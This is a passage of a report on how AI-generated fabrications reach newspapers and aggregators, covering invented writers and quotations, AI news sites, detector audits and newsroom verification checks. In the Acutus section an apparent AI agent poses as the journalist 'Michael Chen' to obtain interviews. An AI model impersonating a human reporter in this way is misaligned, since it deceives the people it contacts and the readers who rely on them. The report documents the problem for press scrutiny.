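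*Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reported that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the supplement. The company said the freelancer had used AI without disclosing it, but an editor could have found the mistakes without knowing that. Looking up 15 titles at a minute each takes 15 minutes, and there was time to do it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), Buscaglia had assembled the supplement in February, about three months before the papers printed it.

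The papers seem to have treated the "Heat Index" supplement much like the comics and puzzles they buy from the same company. The Sun-Times circulation department licensed it, according to a statement quoted by Popverse. Crosswords don't need fact-checking the way articles do, but "Heat Index" contained articles. According to AV Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop*, it quoted a made-up professor of leisure studies, "Dr. Jennifer Campos". An article on hammocks cited journal references that were apparently fictitious or that nobody could verify.

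Buscaglia took all the blame. He wrote in an email quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* that newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate". King Features first said that a "handful" of publications had used the supplement, then said that only these two had.

Sports Illustrated had a similar problem in 2023 with product reviews from a company called AdVon Commerce, some of which carried the names of writers who did not exist. According to an AP report in Fortune (2023), the magazine said AdVon had assured it that humans wrote and edited the articles, and that AdVon's writers had used pen names. Sports Illustrated removed the articles and ended the partnership.

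Futurism later investigated AdVon and described a training video in which a manager opens an article on yoga mats by "Damon Ward", one of the invented Sports Illustrated writers. In the company's publishing system, the article's source field reads "AI". AdVon often used the same invented writer at several publications, so a reader who looked one up might have found what looked like a busy career. AdVon, which sold the articles, had given Sports Illustrated an assurance about how they were made.

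### How aggregators choose stories

Google Discover is a feed of stories on Android phones and in Google's apps. It chooses them based on a person's searches and activity in other apps, and works "without human oversight", according to Press Gazette. Software like this can estimate whether somebody will want to read about a new tax on pensioners much more easily than it can check whether the tax exists.

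In early 2024, Google told 404 Media that it did not focus on whether a human or an AI had written an article. The policy is defensible because AI can help write accurate stories, but it lets AI-generated sites compete with newsrooms on the same terms. Futurism's *Slopageddon Watch* describes one such site called Science Magazine, which is unrelated to the journal Science. When readers searched for the Blue Ghost lunar lander, Google's Top Stories showed the site alongside CNN, Space.com and Reuters. Its article pictured a version of the lander that does not exist.

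By July 2025 the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had identified more than 4,000 AI-generated news sites, Press Gazette reported. Some were former news sites that had replaced their journalists with AI without telling readers. That autumn the consultant Malcolm Coles found invented stories near the top of Google Discover in Britain, and people had viewed such stories tens of millions of times, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem*. Coles told Press Gazette that the operators were probably buying web addresses that previous owners had let lapse and using alarming headlines to attract clicks.

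Google's response took more than a year:

- In November 2025 it said it was "actively working on a fix", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Working On Fixing Google Discover AI Spam Problem* (2025) noted.
- In August 2026 it updated its spam filters. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, says the update reportedly concentrated on mass-produced AI text.
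- On the night of 3 November 2026 it dropped nine French AI-generated sites from Discover. Together they had supplied about 2% of the articles the feed showed in France.
- By early December 2026 Discover was drawing on signals that Google Search uses against low-quality AI content, and had an eligibility check, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*.

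The details of the French removals come from Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), an AI-written summary that no human read before publication. It credits the French news site Next, so a reporter should check the figures there before repeating them.

If the summary is accurate, four of the nine sites were sections of the websites of two established newspapers, Ouest-France and 20 Minutes. A subcontractor called SICESI ran those sections. Readers who trusted the newspaper's name in the web address were in much the same position as those who saw the Inquirer's name on the cover of "Heat Index".

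MSN, Microsoft's news site, republishes other outlets' stories, some of which arrive through another company. Gadget Review, a technology site, used one called Simple Feed. At its peak in August 2025, Gadget Review got up to two million page views a day from MSN, or 98% of its traffic. Brooker (2026) reported in *MSN removes publishers from platform without notice* that Microsoft removed Gadget Review and other independent publishers a year later.

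Microsoft said it reviews its partners for "business, quality and operational considerations". Nothing suggests that these publishers had run AI fakes. Gadget Review's founder thought MSN was moving towards larger media brands, but favouring large brands would not have kept out a supplement printed by the Sun-Times and the Inquirer. The unlabelled Adobe image that DW found on NewsBreak in November 2023 also reached readers through an aggregator.

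### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media, the network that admitted using bylines of people who did not exist, bought publications that already had a reputation, including VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily. It then filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026). Former insiders told Dupré and Christian that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted AI.

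The company claimed in a paid 2025 press release that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't easily check. Futurism's reporters saw the company's articles at the top of Google News's personalised "For You" page, often several slight variations on one story. Maggie Ortlieb, who founded VegOut and ran it for about ten years, said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website", according to AV Club's *Read This*.

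The company acknowledged, to varying degrees, using AI to help with writing, but Futurism concluded that AI had generated much of the material entirely. Much of the material disappeared from the sites once the reporters began asking questions.

Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, reported on 30 September that Google appeared to have acted after their investigation came out, though it gave them only a generic comment. They also reported that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing "for now". But the company also publishes The Blog Herald, where *Justin Brown*, the author page of one of the three brothers, lists an article dated 18 October. Nothing on the page shows whether AI wrote the article.

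Real journalists' bylines can also appear on stories they didn't write. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, watched several local outlets for months, according to *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Deck, 2026). It found that at least three journalists at one New Jersey site had stories on their author pages that they had not written. An editor elsewhere who checked those names would have found real local reporters.

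### The Wire by Acutus

The Wire by Acutus, a news site launched in December 2025, offered its stories free to any publisher as a "wire service" instead of buying an established title. In April 2026, Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that AI had apparently produced nearly all of the site's stories.

Johnston, who runs a group that investigates AI companies, put all 94 of the site's articles through the AI detector Pangram, which classified only three as human work. The site's code was better evidence, because it contained a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and records of each article's automated review. A typical review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last, and somebody pressed "publish" ten seconds later. The system marked 42 articles "needs_revision", but the site published them anyway.

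Acutus also collected comments from real people. "Michael Chen", almost certainly an AI agent, emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, offering only a written interview. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that Chen also wrote to PauseAI in February. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, said on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. His name then made an Acutus story look more like the work of a newsroom.

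It is less certain who paid for this. Patrick Hynes, the president of the PR firm Novus Public Affairs, promoted Acutus articles online, and one article quoted him as a source. Several others suited his firm's clients. The chief executive of one client, the consultancy Targeted Victory, co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor a16z. Johnston inferred that the fund may have been using Acutus. Landymore, in *Pressing Matter*, wrote only of "purported links". That caution seems right, because sharing a consultant doesn't show that OpenAI or the fund ordered any articles.

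OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from Acutus, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. In August the site was still online but had published nothing since April. It had attracted almost no readers, and Johnston does not name any outlet that took its free stories.

### When copies look like confirmation

Outlets also copy from each other without a syndicator or an aggregator. In January 2026, an AI-made picture circulated that seemed to show Nicolás Maduro in a solitary cell in New York. This picture was different from the arrest picture that Funke had run. Fact-checkers at Colombia Check exposed the cell picture that month, but about two months later at least six Taiwanese outlets, including Liberty Times and Yahoo News Taiwan, published it as real. They reported that Maduro had shouted "I am the president of Venezuela!" in the middle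 of the night.

Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture, even in Yahoo's heavily reprocessed copy. It could not establish whether Maduro had shouted anything. A reporter searching for confirmation that March would have found half a dozen news sites giving the same account with the same fake picture.

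Invented quotations can spread in the same way. In June 2025 the technology site WinBuzzer quoted Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, on a lawsuit against Microsoft. EFF found that she had never said the quoted words and that the link to her supposed article led nowhere. The journalist used the quotation again in July and August. He apologised when EFF contacted him, and said he must have relied too much on AI.

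The Arabian Post went further and quoted a "Linh Nguyen" of the foundation, but nobody there could remember such a person. It removed the article after a complaint. WebProNews did not answer a complaint about one false quotation and later published another.

Tobitt notes that even The New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a direct quotation. Another reporter would have had little reason to doubt a quotation in that paper.

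AI tools can also repeat the error. Some of the false stories Coles found on Discover also appeared in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Acutus gave AI companies' crawlers broad access to its pages and included a file that described Acutus to chatbots as "independent journalism". A reporter who checks a doubtful story by asking a chatbot may therefore get the same story back.

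Reporters can avoid this by tracing a claim to its first publication and counting its origins rather than the sites that repeat it. For a quotation, they can search for the exact words, find the earliest copy and ask the person quoted. With McSherry, clicking the link would have been enough to raise doubts. An image search for the Maduro picture might have turned up the January copies and perhaps Colombia Check's article. If the trail ends at an anonymous post or a dead link, the reporter has no confirmation, however many outlets carry the story.

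A fabrication is harder to trace when sites reword what they copy, because a search for the exact phrase misses the reworded versions. The first article may also have disappeared. One WebProNews article with a false quotation no longer seems to be on the site, but the Internet Archive saved a copy.

People who write about the media can spread fabrications too. The newsletter post *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* repeated a story from The Editorial, a site that appeared to be entirely AI-generated. Some of the newspapers that had supposedly closed still seemed to exist. The newsletter's author added a correction after somebody pointed out the problem.

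## How much of this material gets published?

Nobody has measured how often newsrooms publish fabrications from outside suppliers. The two closest studies are a German survey, which asked people who buy pictures whether they had ever published AI images by accident, and an American audit, which ran 186,000 newspaper articles through an AI detector. Both suggest that AI-made material gets published fairly often, but neither shows how much of it was fabricated or who supplied it.

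### The German survey

The survey, in which Bauernschmitt also asked picture agencies about the size of their catalogues, ran online from 4 January to 28 February 2026. Ten professional associations invited people to take part. Of the 534 who did, 232 buy pictures for newspapers, magazines, websites, advertising or PR.

Of the 225 buyers who answered the question, 23.6% (about 53) said that they or their publication had at some point unintentionally published AI-generated pictures or videos. A year earlier, 18.6% of 226 (about 42) said so. The difference of about 11 people is weak evidence for what Bauernschmitt calls a clear increase, because even if both samples had been random, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

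People chose whether to answer, so the samples weren't random. Those who had been embarrassed by an AI image may have been more willing than others to take a survey about AI. The survey's funder, dpa Picture Alliance, also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells photographs to the same buyers.

Only 50.9% of the buyers worked for journalistic media. Another 28.7% worked in advertising or PR, and the rest for other kinds of publication. Bauernschmitt reports some answers separately for journalists, but not this one, so the 23.6% covers all buyers. About 117 of them were journalists. The newsroom figure could be anywhere from zero, if no journalist answered "yes", to about 45%, if every "yes" came from a journalist.

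The question also doesn't distinguish accidents by number or seriousness. A buyer who once used an AI-made couple to illustrate household debt gives the same answer as one who published ten fake war photographs. And a large share of publications can have had accidents even if a very small share of pictures are bad. The buyers who gave figures said their publications ran about 2.3 million pictures in 2025. If each of the 53 had made one mistake that year, that would be about one picture in 43,000.

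But respondents can only report the accidents they know about. The survey closed just before ANP removed SalamPix's pictures in early March. A picture editor at Der Spiegel could have answered "no" in good faith in February, then learned a few weeks later that the magazine had been publishing AI-made pictures from Iran.

In its position paper that June, the BVPA wrote that manipulated or AI-generated pictures had reached journalism through international distribution routes in isolated cases ("vereinzelt"). This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because the association was describing one route over a few months, while Bauernschmitt asked about any accident at any time. The association also could only have known about cases that somebody had discovered.

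### The American audit

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) examined articles directly instead of asking editors about them. From a list of 6,175 newspaper websites, they kept the 1,528 that they could reach and that had an active RSS feed (an automatic list of a site's latest articles). They downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each newspaper about twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025.

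Pangram, a commercial detector whose makers include some of the paper's authors, classified 5.2% of the 186,507 articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. In mixed articles, some passages looked AI-written and others human-written. AI may have drafted several paragraphs or only polished them.

| Articles, summer 2025 | Flagged as partly or wholly AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
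| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal | 4.6% |
| News articles in the same three papers | 0.7% |

A few small papers heavily skew the figures for the whole group. At the median paper with a circulation below 100,000, Pangram flagged only 2.9% of articles. One paper in the sample, the Argonaut, was entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters.

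Newspapers probably produced much of the 9.1% themselves. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather articles from one owner, Advance Publications, which tells readers that it uses AI for weather reports. But of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues read from different newspapers, only seven disclosed any use of AI.

Opinion pages are better evidence about outside material, because guests write many of the columns. In the three national papers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to be flagged. Most of the writers with flagged pieces were occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists, while veteran columnists had almost no flagged pieces. These guests were mostly prominent people writing under their own names, but a detector can't show whether a flagged column came from a real person who used a chatbot or from an invented columnist such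 as "Ervin B. Hoskins".

Semafor, a news site, repeated part of this exercise in August 2026. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest columns in the same three papers as at least 80% AI, and another 40 as partly AI-generated. Together these were 16% of the columns, compared with 4.6% the summer before. The real increase is probably smaller, because the earlier figure included staff columnists.

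### What "8.2 times" means

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked by hand 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 articles in the first group and 5 in the second.

The figure of 8.2 times therefore compares how many AI and human-written articles contained a false claim, not how many false claims they contained. It leaves out mixed articles. It is also imprecise because it rests on only five human-written articles, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 20.

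We also cannot conclude that AI caused the whole difference. AI articles were more common at some small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind. A fairer test would compare AI and human articles on the same subjects from the same papers.

The errors that Russell and colleagues call "hallucinated claims" range from wrong numbers to invented speech. In an article about its own history, the Advocate-Messenger said it printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week. In a Suncoast News article about a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations did not match the transcript. The Suncoast News error is a fabrication in the sense relevant to this report, but nothing suggests that an outside supplier was responsible for it.

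If the two samples are typical, about 4,000 of the AI-generated articles in the audit contained a false claim, compared with about 8,500 of the human-written ones. An AI-generated article was much more likely to contain one, but the human-written total is higher because the audit included far more human-written articles.

### Agency copy and quotations

The audit included agency and syndicated articles. Russell and colleagues found 16,580 articles that were identical or very similar to another in the sample, and AP supplied about a quarter of them. If 20 papers ran the same AI-written article, the audit could count it 20 times.

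Pangram labelled 3.1% of the identical copies as AI-generated, but 14.3% of the similar ones. Some papers may have used AI to reword a story they received. Routine texts could also explain part of the difference, since the duplicates included 404 weather alerts from Advance. We can't tell from these figures how much AI text the suppliers themselves sent out, and an article that only one paper in the sample bought wouldn't show up as a duplicate.

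AI-generated answers in syndicated advice columns were even harder to count. Russell and colleagues found some in "Dear Annie", a popular column, but couldn't measure how often they appeared because the column runs on so many websites.

Their analysis of quotations is the closest to a count of outside material. They ran the longer quotations through Pangram separately and found 1,376 articles with at least one that looked AI-generated. In 973 of these, the rest of the article was apparently human-written, so somebody had probably sent the reporter a prepared statement. One such quotation, in the Calexico Chronicle, praised a grant for more shade on school campuses.

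An official who approves a statement written by a chatbot has still made the statement, so we can't treat the 973 as fabrications. The analysis left out quotations shorter than about 40 words, because detectors are less reliable on short texts. That excludes many of the one-sentence tips through which invented experts get into newspapers.

### Other measurements

The American figures are more than a year old. The audit's team announced on its website, AI News Audit (2025), that it had added articles published up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram. The announcement gave no new overall percentage.

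An earlier study, *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted one as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors agreed. Among opinion pieces in local papers, the AI-generated share rose about tenfold after ChatGPT's release. Hardly anyone was using AI to write columns before then, so the starting figure is very small and consists largely of detector errors. The share can therefore still be small after a tenfold increase.

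In Turkey, Ozdemir (2026), in *From Perceptions To Evidence*, trained a classifier to recognise news that ChatGPT had rewritten, and applied it to more than 3,500 articles from three large outlets. It flagged about 2.5%. In testing, however, the classifier had got roughly 3% of articles wrong. The usual correction for such errors is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

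With a false-positive rate of 3% and a detection rate of 97%, the estimated rate of AI rewriting is (2.5 − 3) ÷ (97 − 3), or slightly less than zero. This is consistent with no AI rewriting in these outlets, but doesn't prove there was none.

Ozdemir also describes a mistake that a classifier would probably miss. In January 2026 a Turkish newspaper printed a line-up for the football club Fenerbahçe that included players who had already left. When Ozdemir asked ChatGPT for the team, it produced nearly the same list. If the newspaper also got its line-up from ChatGPT, the error came from inside the newsroom.

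We know more about how much AI text newsrooms are offered than about how much they publish. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that Pangram found AI text in 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026, about twice the share a year earlier. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from such findings. A reporter who rejected every release with AI text would lose about half of what PR Newswire carries, including accurate announcements.

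### Why lists of known cases fall short

The cases in the previous sections can't show how much of this material gets published. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of image generators, includes a timeline of documented AI fakes from March 2023 to July 2026, with a warning that it does not measure how often such fakes occur. A fake gets into such a timeline only if somebody notices it and makes it public.

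Whether a fake is discovered often depends on luck. Wired became suspicious of Margaux Blanchard because of a payment form, and the false Caroline Williams happened to write to an editor who knew the real one. An outlet may also remove a bad article without telling anyone. Nobody knows how likely a fake is to be found, so we can't estimate the number of undiscovered cases from the discovered ones.

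Discovery also depends on where people look. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, describes people who use the detector to search for AI writing. Pangram has helped reveal such writing at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Exposing a smaller paper, such as the Suncoast News, brings less recognition. Lists of cases therefore tend to overrepresent famous titles, although Russell and colleagues found much more AI text in smaller ones. If more people start looking, the number of known cases can rise even when the number of fakes doesn't.

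There is no obvious unit for counting this material. SalamPix could be counted as one incident, about 1,000 suspect pictures, or every article that used one of them. Press Gazette's list could be counted as more than 50 experts or as their more than 1,000 appearances.

### What a proper count would need

Good measurements already exist for AI text on the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24% of webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a margin of about one percentage point, using a random sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) relied on a single detector, Open Pangram, for its 490,000 English-language texts.

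Visokay and colleagues used a second detector for English pages and corrected for both detectors' errors. Pages from before 2022 were especially useful because almost anything a detector flagged in them had to be a false alarm. The researchers also allowed for error rates that differ by language, length and type of website. Researchers could apply the same method to newspapers, but they would still be measuring AI text rather than fabrication.

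To count fabrications supplied from outside newsrooms, researchers would have to draw a random sample of published items and save copies before any outlet could delete them. They would need the outlets' help to identify who supplied each item, since a freelancer's article can look like a staff reporter's. Then they would have to phone the people quoted, ask for original picture files and confirm that the writers exist. An AI detector could help them decide what to check first, but they would also have to check items it hadn't flagged, because people can invent an expert or stage a photograph without AI.

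This would take a lot of work if fabrications are rare. Suppose Melcher is right, and about one agency picture in 1,000 is a fake that has passed every check. A random sample of 1,000 pictures would have a 37% chance of containing no fakes. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, but checking it at an hour per picture would take five people a year. Researchers could reduce the work by sampling more heavily where they expect trouble, such as emailed expert comments and first-time freelancers, and adjusting the totals afterwards to correct for the uneven sampling.

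Some items would remain unresolved even then. Press Gazette never established whether Signal the News's lottery winners existed, and anyone counting carefully would have to list such cases separately rather than as real or fake.

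## Which checks by agencies, editors and fact-checkers have caught fakes?

Most of the fakes described so far were discovered through ordinary office work rather than image analysis or AI detection. Somebody asked for bank details, searched for a person and found no trace of them, or got a warning from a colleague elsewhere.

| Case | What raised the doubt | Who raised it | Before or after publication |
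|---|---|---|---|
| Adnan Hajj's Beirut picture | A blog post questioned it | A Reuters photographer who read the post | After |
| SalamPix's war pictures | Doubts about the supplier's material | Belga, which warned ANP | After |
| "Barbara Santini", psychologist | No entry on the professional registers | Press Gazette | After |
| A supposed former British Airways pilot | No proof that he was real | Lisa Minot of The Sun | Before |
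| "Margaux Blanchard" at Wired | Missing payment details | Wired's staff | After |
| "Margaux Blanchard" at Dispatch | An odd pitch | The editor, Jacob Furedi | Before |
| The Mississippi Free Press columnist | An invoice in another name | The opinion editor, Kevin Edwards | After |
| "Victoria Goldiee" | No trace of her Canadian articles | Nicholas Hune-Brown of The Local | Before at The Local, after at four other publications |
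| The false Caroline Williams | A message to the real one | An editor at Nature who knew her | Before at Nature, but Science published an article |
| "Ervin B. Hoskins" | Instructions that the operators gave ChatGPT | OpenAI | After |
| The false Corynne McSherry quotation | She had never said it | Her employer, EFF | After |

None of these 11 discoveries is known to have begun with an AI detector. Wired tried two detectors on Blanchard's article, and neither flagged it.

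The table isn't a fair comparison of methods, though, because it includes only cases that were reported. A published columnist exposed by an invoice is more likely to make the news than a pitch that an editor deleted after running it through a detector. Tobitt notes that commissioning editors sometimes catch false journalists before publication, and presumably many more such cases have gone unreported.

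The checks that worked took little effort, and most could have been done earlier. Wired and the Mississippi Free Press both discovered the problems with their writers from paperwork that arrived after the article was online. The same check a week or two earlier would have been enough to catch the problems before publication.

### What the agencies require

AP tells its journalists to try to identify the original source of outside material, run a reverse image search, and look for similar reports from trusted media. If they have "any doubt at all" about the material's authenticity, they should not use it. The guidance dates from August 2023, when Poynter (2023) summarised it. It also bars AP's staff from using generative AI to add or remove anything in a photograph, video or recording. AP may transmit an AI-made picture that is itself the subject of a news story, if the caption clearly labels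 it.

Looking for similar reports is the weakest of the three steps, as the fake picture of Maduro in a cell showed. It helps only if the other outlet had its own photographer or source.

AP also asks its journalists to make sure material from other sources contains no AI-generated content. This is sensible for photographs but hard to apply to text, because so many press releases now contain some AI writing.

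According to AFP's *How we work*, the agency's fact-checkers may not use the result of an AI-detection tool on its own and must always carry out other checks, such as a reverse image search. The agency says that much of its verification still concerns less sophisticated kinds of falsification. Only 754 of the 6,855 fact-checks it published in 2025, or 11%, were about AI.

Written rules leave a lot to judgement, so someone has to be available to decide. AFP tells staff who are unsure about its sourcing rules that they can contact the chief editor's department at any hour for advice or a final decision, but a small newspaper that buys pictures at night may have nobody to ask.

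Reuters attaches a warning to some pictures it passes on. A photograph from Donald Trump's social media account, which appeared with Raw Story's *'What's even the point?'*, carries the credit "Handout via REUTERS", followed by a notice in capitals that a third party supplied the image. This is much harder to overlook than the single word "via" in Getty's credits. An editor can learn from the notice that Reuters did not take the picture, but not whether Reuters could verify it.

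### Three pictures of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, The New York Times had three pictures that appeared to show him in custody. Two were on several websites. Trump had posted the third on Truth Social, his social network, with a caption saying Maduro was aboard the USS Iwo Jima, an American warship. The paper published only the one Trump had posted. Meaghan Looram, its director of photography, explained the decision in a column the next day. CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026) summarises and criticises her column.

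Fact-checkers elsewhere examined what seem to be the same two rejected pictures. One shows Maduro in a white suit, seated among soldiers, and the other shows agents leading him away from an aircraft. Comparing their work with the Times's shows the usual sequence of checks and how much each one can establish.

Checkers generally begin by looking for **the earliest copy** of a picture, which can settle the matter at once. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* reports that one picture shared as the captured Maduro in fact showed Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician arrested by Ukrainian forces in 2022. The search is less conclusive for a new picture. Malashenko (2026), in *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced*, used a Google tool that lists where an image has appeared to check the seated picture, and found no government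 site, official or credible news organisation as its source. But a genuine leak might not have had such a source either. The search traced Trump's picture to Trump, but he presumably hadn't taken it, so its original source remained unclear.

The next thing to look for is **the original file** or, failing that, the best copy available. The aircraft picture first spread as what looked like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker. Somebody had added a date stamp and a grainy effect. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026), from a fact-checking network of European broadcasters, explains that a photograph of a screen is harder to test than an original file. The network found a clearer copy, and Google's detector found a SynthID watermark in parts of it. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, got the same result from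 uncropped copies, and so did AFP's fact-checkers, as Chopra reports.

Trump's picture was of poor quality, possibly a photograph of a printout or a screen, and somebody had cropped it, probably on every side. Cropping can remove the details that would show a picture is old. Judging by the file alone, an editor would have had about as much reason to reject the genuine picture as the fake.

The next check is **the place and time**. The seated picture has two rows of windows in the background. Malashenko compared them with photographs and footage of the ship, plane and helicopter that took Maduro to New York, and none had windows like that. The Times's analysts had also noticed these windows and couldn't match them to any aircraft they knew. In the other picture, the aircraft had non-standard landing gear and the guards' badges matched no known unit, according to EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes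 outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026). Trump's caption named a place, but the crop left so little of the scene that it wasn't clear who was standing next to Maduro.

**Comparison with other photographs** produced some clues that were weaker than they looked. Maduro wears a white suit in one picture, a blue jacket in another and a grey tracksuit in Trump's. The Times noted that his clothes differed between the two pictures it rejected, but prisoners change clothes, and later genuine photographs show him in a light blue jacket. PolitiFact noted that the agents in the fake wore military fatigues, while the official beside Maduro in a genuine picture did not. But Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, describes genuine pictures from 5 January in which the people next to him wear military gear, so fatigues alone were not enough to identify a fake.

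The last question is **who took the picture**. On 5 January, an X user called Ian Weber, who describes himself as an AI video art enthusiast, wrote that he had created the aircraft picture with AI. Another set of fakes came from an Instagram account whose owner offered training in AI. Trump's post did not name a photographer, but his government was holding the prisoner.

None of this proved on 3 January that Trump's picture was genuine. Looram acknowledged that the Times has no foolproof way to tell whether a picture is real or AI-made. The editors reasoned that the president's endorsement was news even if the picture turned out to be fake. CounterPunch objects that going along with a liar is not a journalistic virtue, but it considers the decision reasonable and says the picture is authentic by all accounts.

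The argument works only if the newspaper tells readers that Trump posted the picture and that it could not confirm the picture was real. Even then, a president's post is evidence only that the president posted it. Later that month, for example, the White House circulated a manipulated arrest photograph.

In *Wird OSINT-Journalismus jetzt überflüssig?!* (2026), Julia Bayer of DW and Leonard Scharfenberg of Süddeutsche Zeitung recommend much the same order to other journalists. They start with a quick reverse image search and a look at the metadata, then examine the picture for faults, check its logic and estimate its location. They use SynthID and other detection tools only after that, and consult outside experts last. They warn that establishing the place and time and judging whether a scene is plausible are no longer nearly enough, and that reporters have to do more work on sources. An image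 generator can put a convincing Tehran street behind an event that never happened, so it makes sense to check whether a photographer was there.

### How long it takes

Malashenko's article gives an unusually exact idea of how long such work takes, because the names of the screenshot files include the time.

| Time on 5 January | What the screenshot shows |
|---|---|
| 4:39pm | Trump's post, with a different picture |
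| 4:58pm and 5:03pm | Footage of the plane that landed in New York State |
| 5:13pm | Footage of the helicopter that took Maduro on to New York City |
| 5:16pm | The ship, on a US defence department site |
| 5:39pm | Google's results for the picture's source |

The screenshots span just under an hour. Malashenko may well have found some of the material earlier, so the whole job probably took longer. At the end, the article carried the label "Unverified". That was a fair verdict, but a picture editor would still have had to decide whether to use the picture.

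Publishing a fact-check takes more work than giving a colleague a yes or no answer. AFP has 126 fact-checking journalists, who published 6,855 fact-checks last year. If each journalist works 220 days a year, that averages about four working days per fact-check. That average includes time spent on editing, training courses and claims that led nowhere, and many of the fact-checks had nothing to do with pictures.

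Some checks are much faster. Members of the EBU network used SynthID to expose the aircraft picture as a fake hours before the White House released a real photograph. This worked because the fake's maker happened to use a Google tool. The EBU concluded that the first photograph of a major news event "is now more likely to be fake than real", but it gave no count to support this.

Fakes also slow down work on genuine pictures. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch says in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that fakes haven't fundamentally changed how his team investigates possible war crimes, but that it now takes longer to establish what happened. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, says investigations were delayed further during the war with Iran because commercial satellite companies restricted the images that investigators use to confirm a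 location.

Some people also dismiss real pictures as fake. After an American strike killed more than 100 girls at a school in Minab, Iran, opposition media and diaspora accounts claimed that verified pictures of the victims were AI-generated or recycled. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS says they based this only on remarks such as "the lighting is too good". AP's rule against using anything doubtful protects well against fakes, but if a loud accusation is enough to create doubt, anyone can keep a genuine picture out of the news by calling it AI.

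### A debunking that relied on a false picture

In October 2026, three American news outlets reported that a genuine video was fake, citing a manipulated picture as evidence.

Nafisa Fai, a county commissioner in Oregon who immigrated from Somalia, was running for county chair when she spoke at an event in Minneapolis on 10 October. Five days later, an X account called End Wokeness posted a clip that showed an American flag hanging upside down behind her. The Oregon Journalism Project, a news organisation in the state, interviewed Fai on 16 October. A campaign supporter then gave the organisation a different video, in which the flag was the right way up. On 19 October, the Oregon Journalism Project published a story that called the viral clip a "deepfake".

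After readers asked about the conflicting images, the Oregon Journalism Project obtained new ones, which showed that the flag had been upside down. It took its story down the next day, according to its *Editor's Note, October 20*. Lookout Eugene-Springfield had republished the story that same morning and had to withdraw it too, according to its *Editor's note* (2026).

The news company Axios had also told its readers that the viral video was doctored, and had shown them pictures of the flag hanging correctly. It withdrew the report and indicated that the pictures had come from the Oregon Journalism Project, according to *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (Slager, 2026), an opinion piece on the media site Mediaite. Slager thinks Axios was dodging responsibility. The explanation does tell readers how the mistake happened, but Axios could have asked where the pictures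 came from before presenting them to its own readers as proof.

It isn't certain that AI was involved. Slager calls the false picture AI-made, while The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) calls it "manipulated". An editor would have needed the same checks whether or not AI was used.

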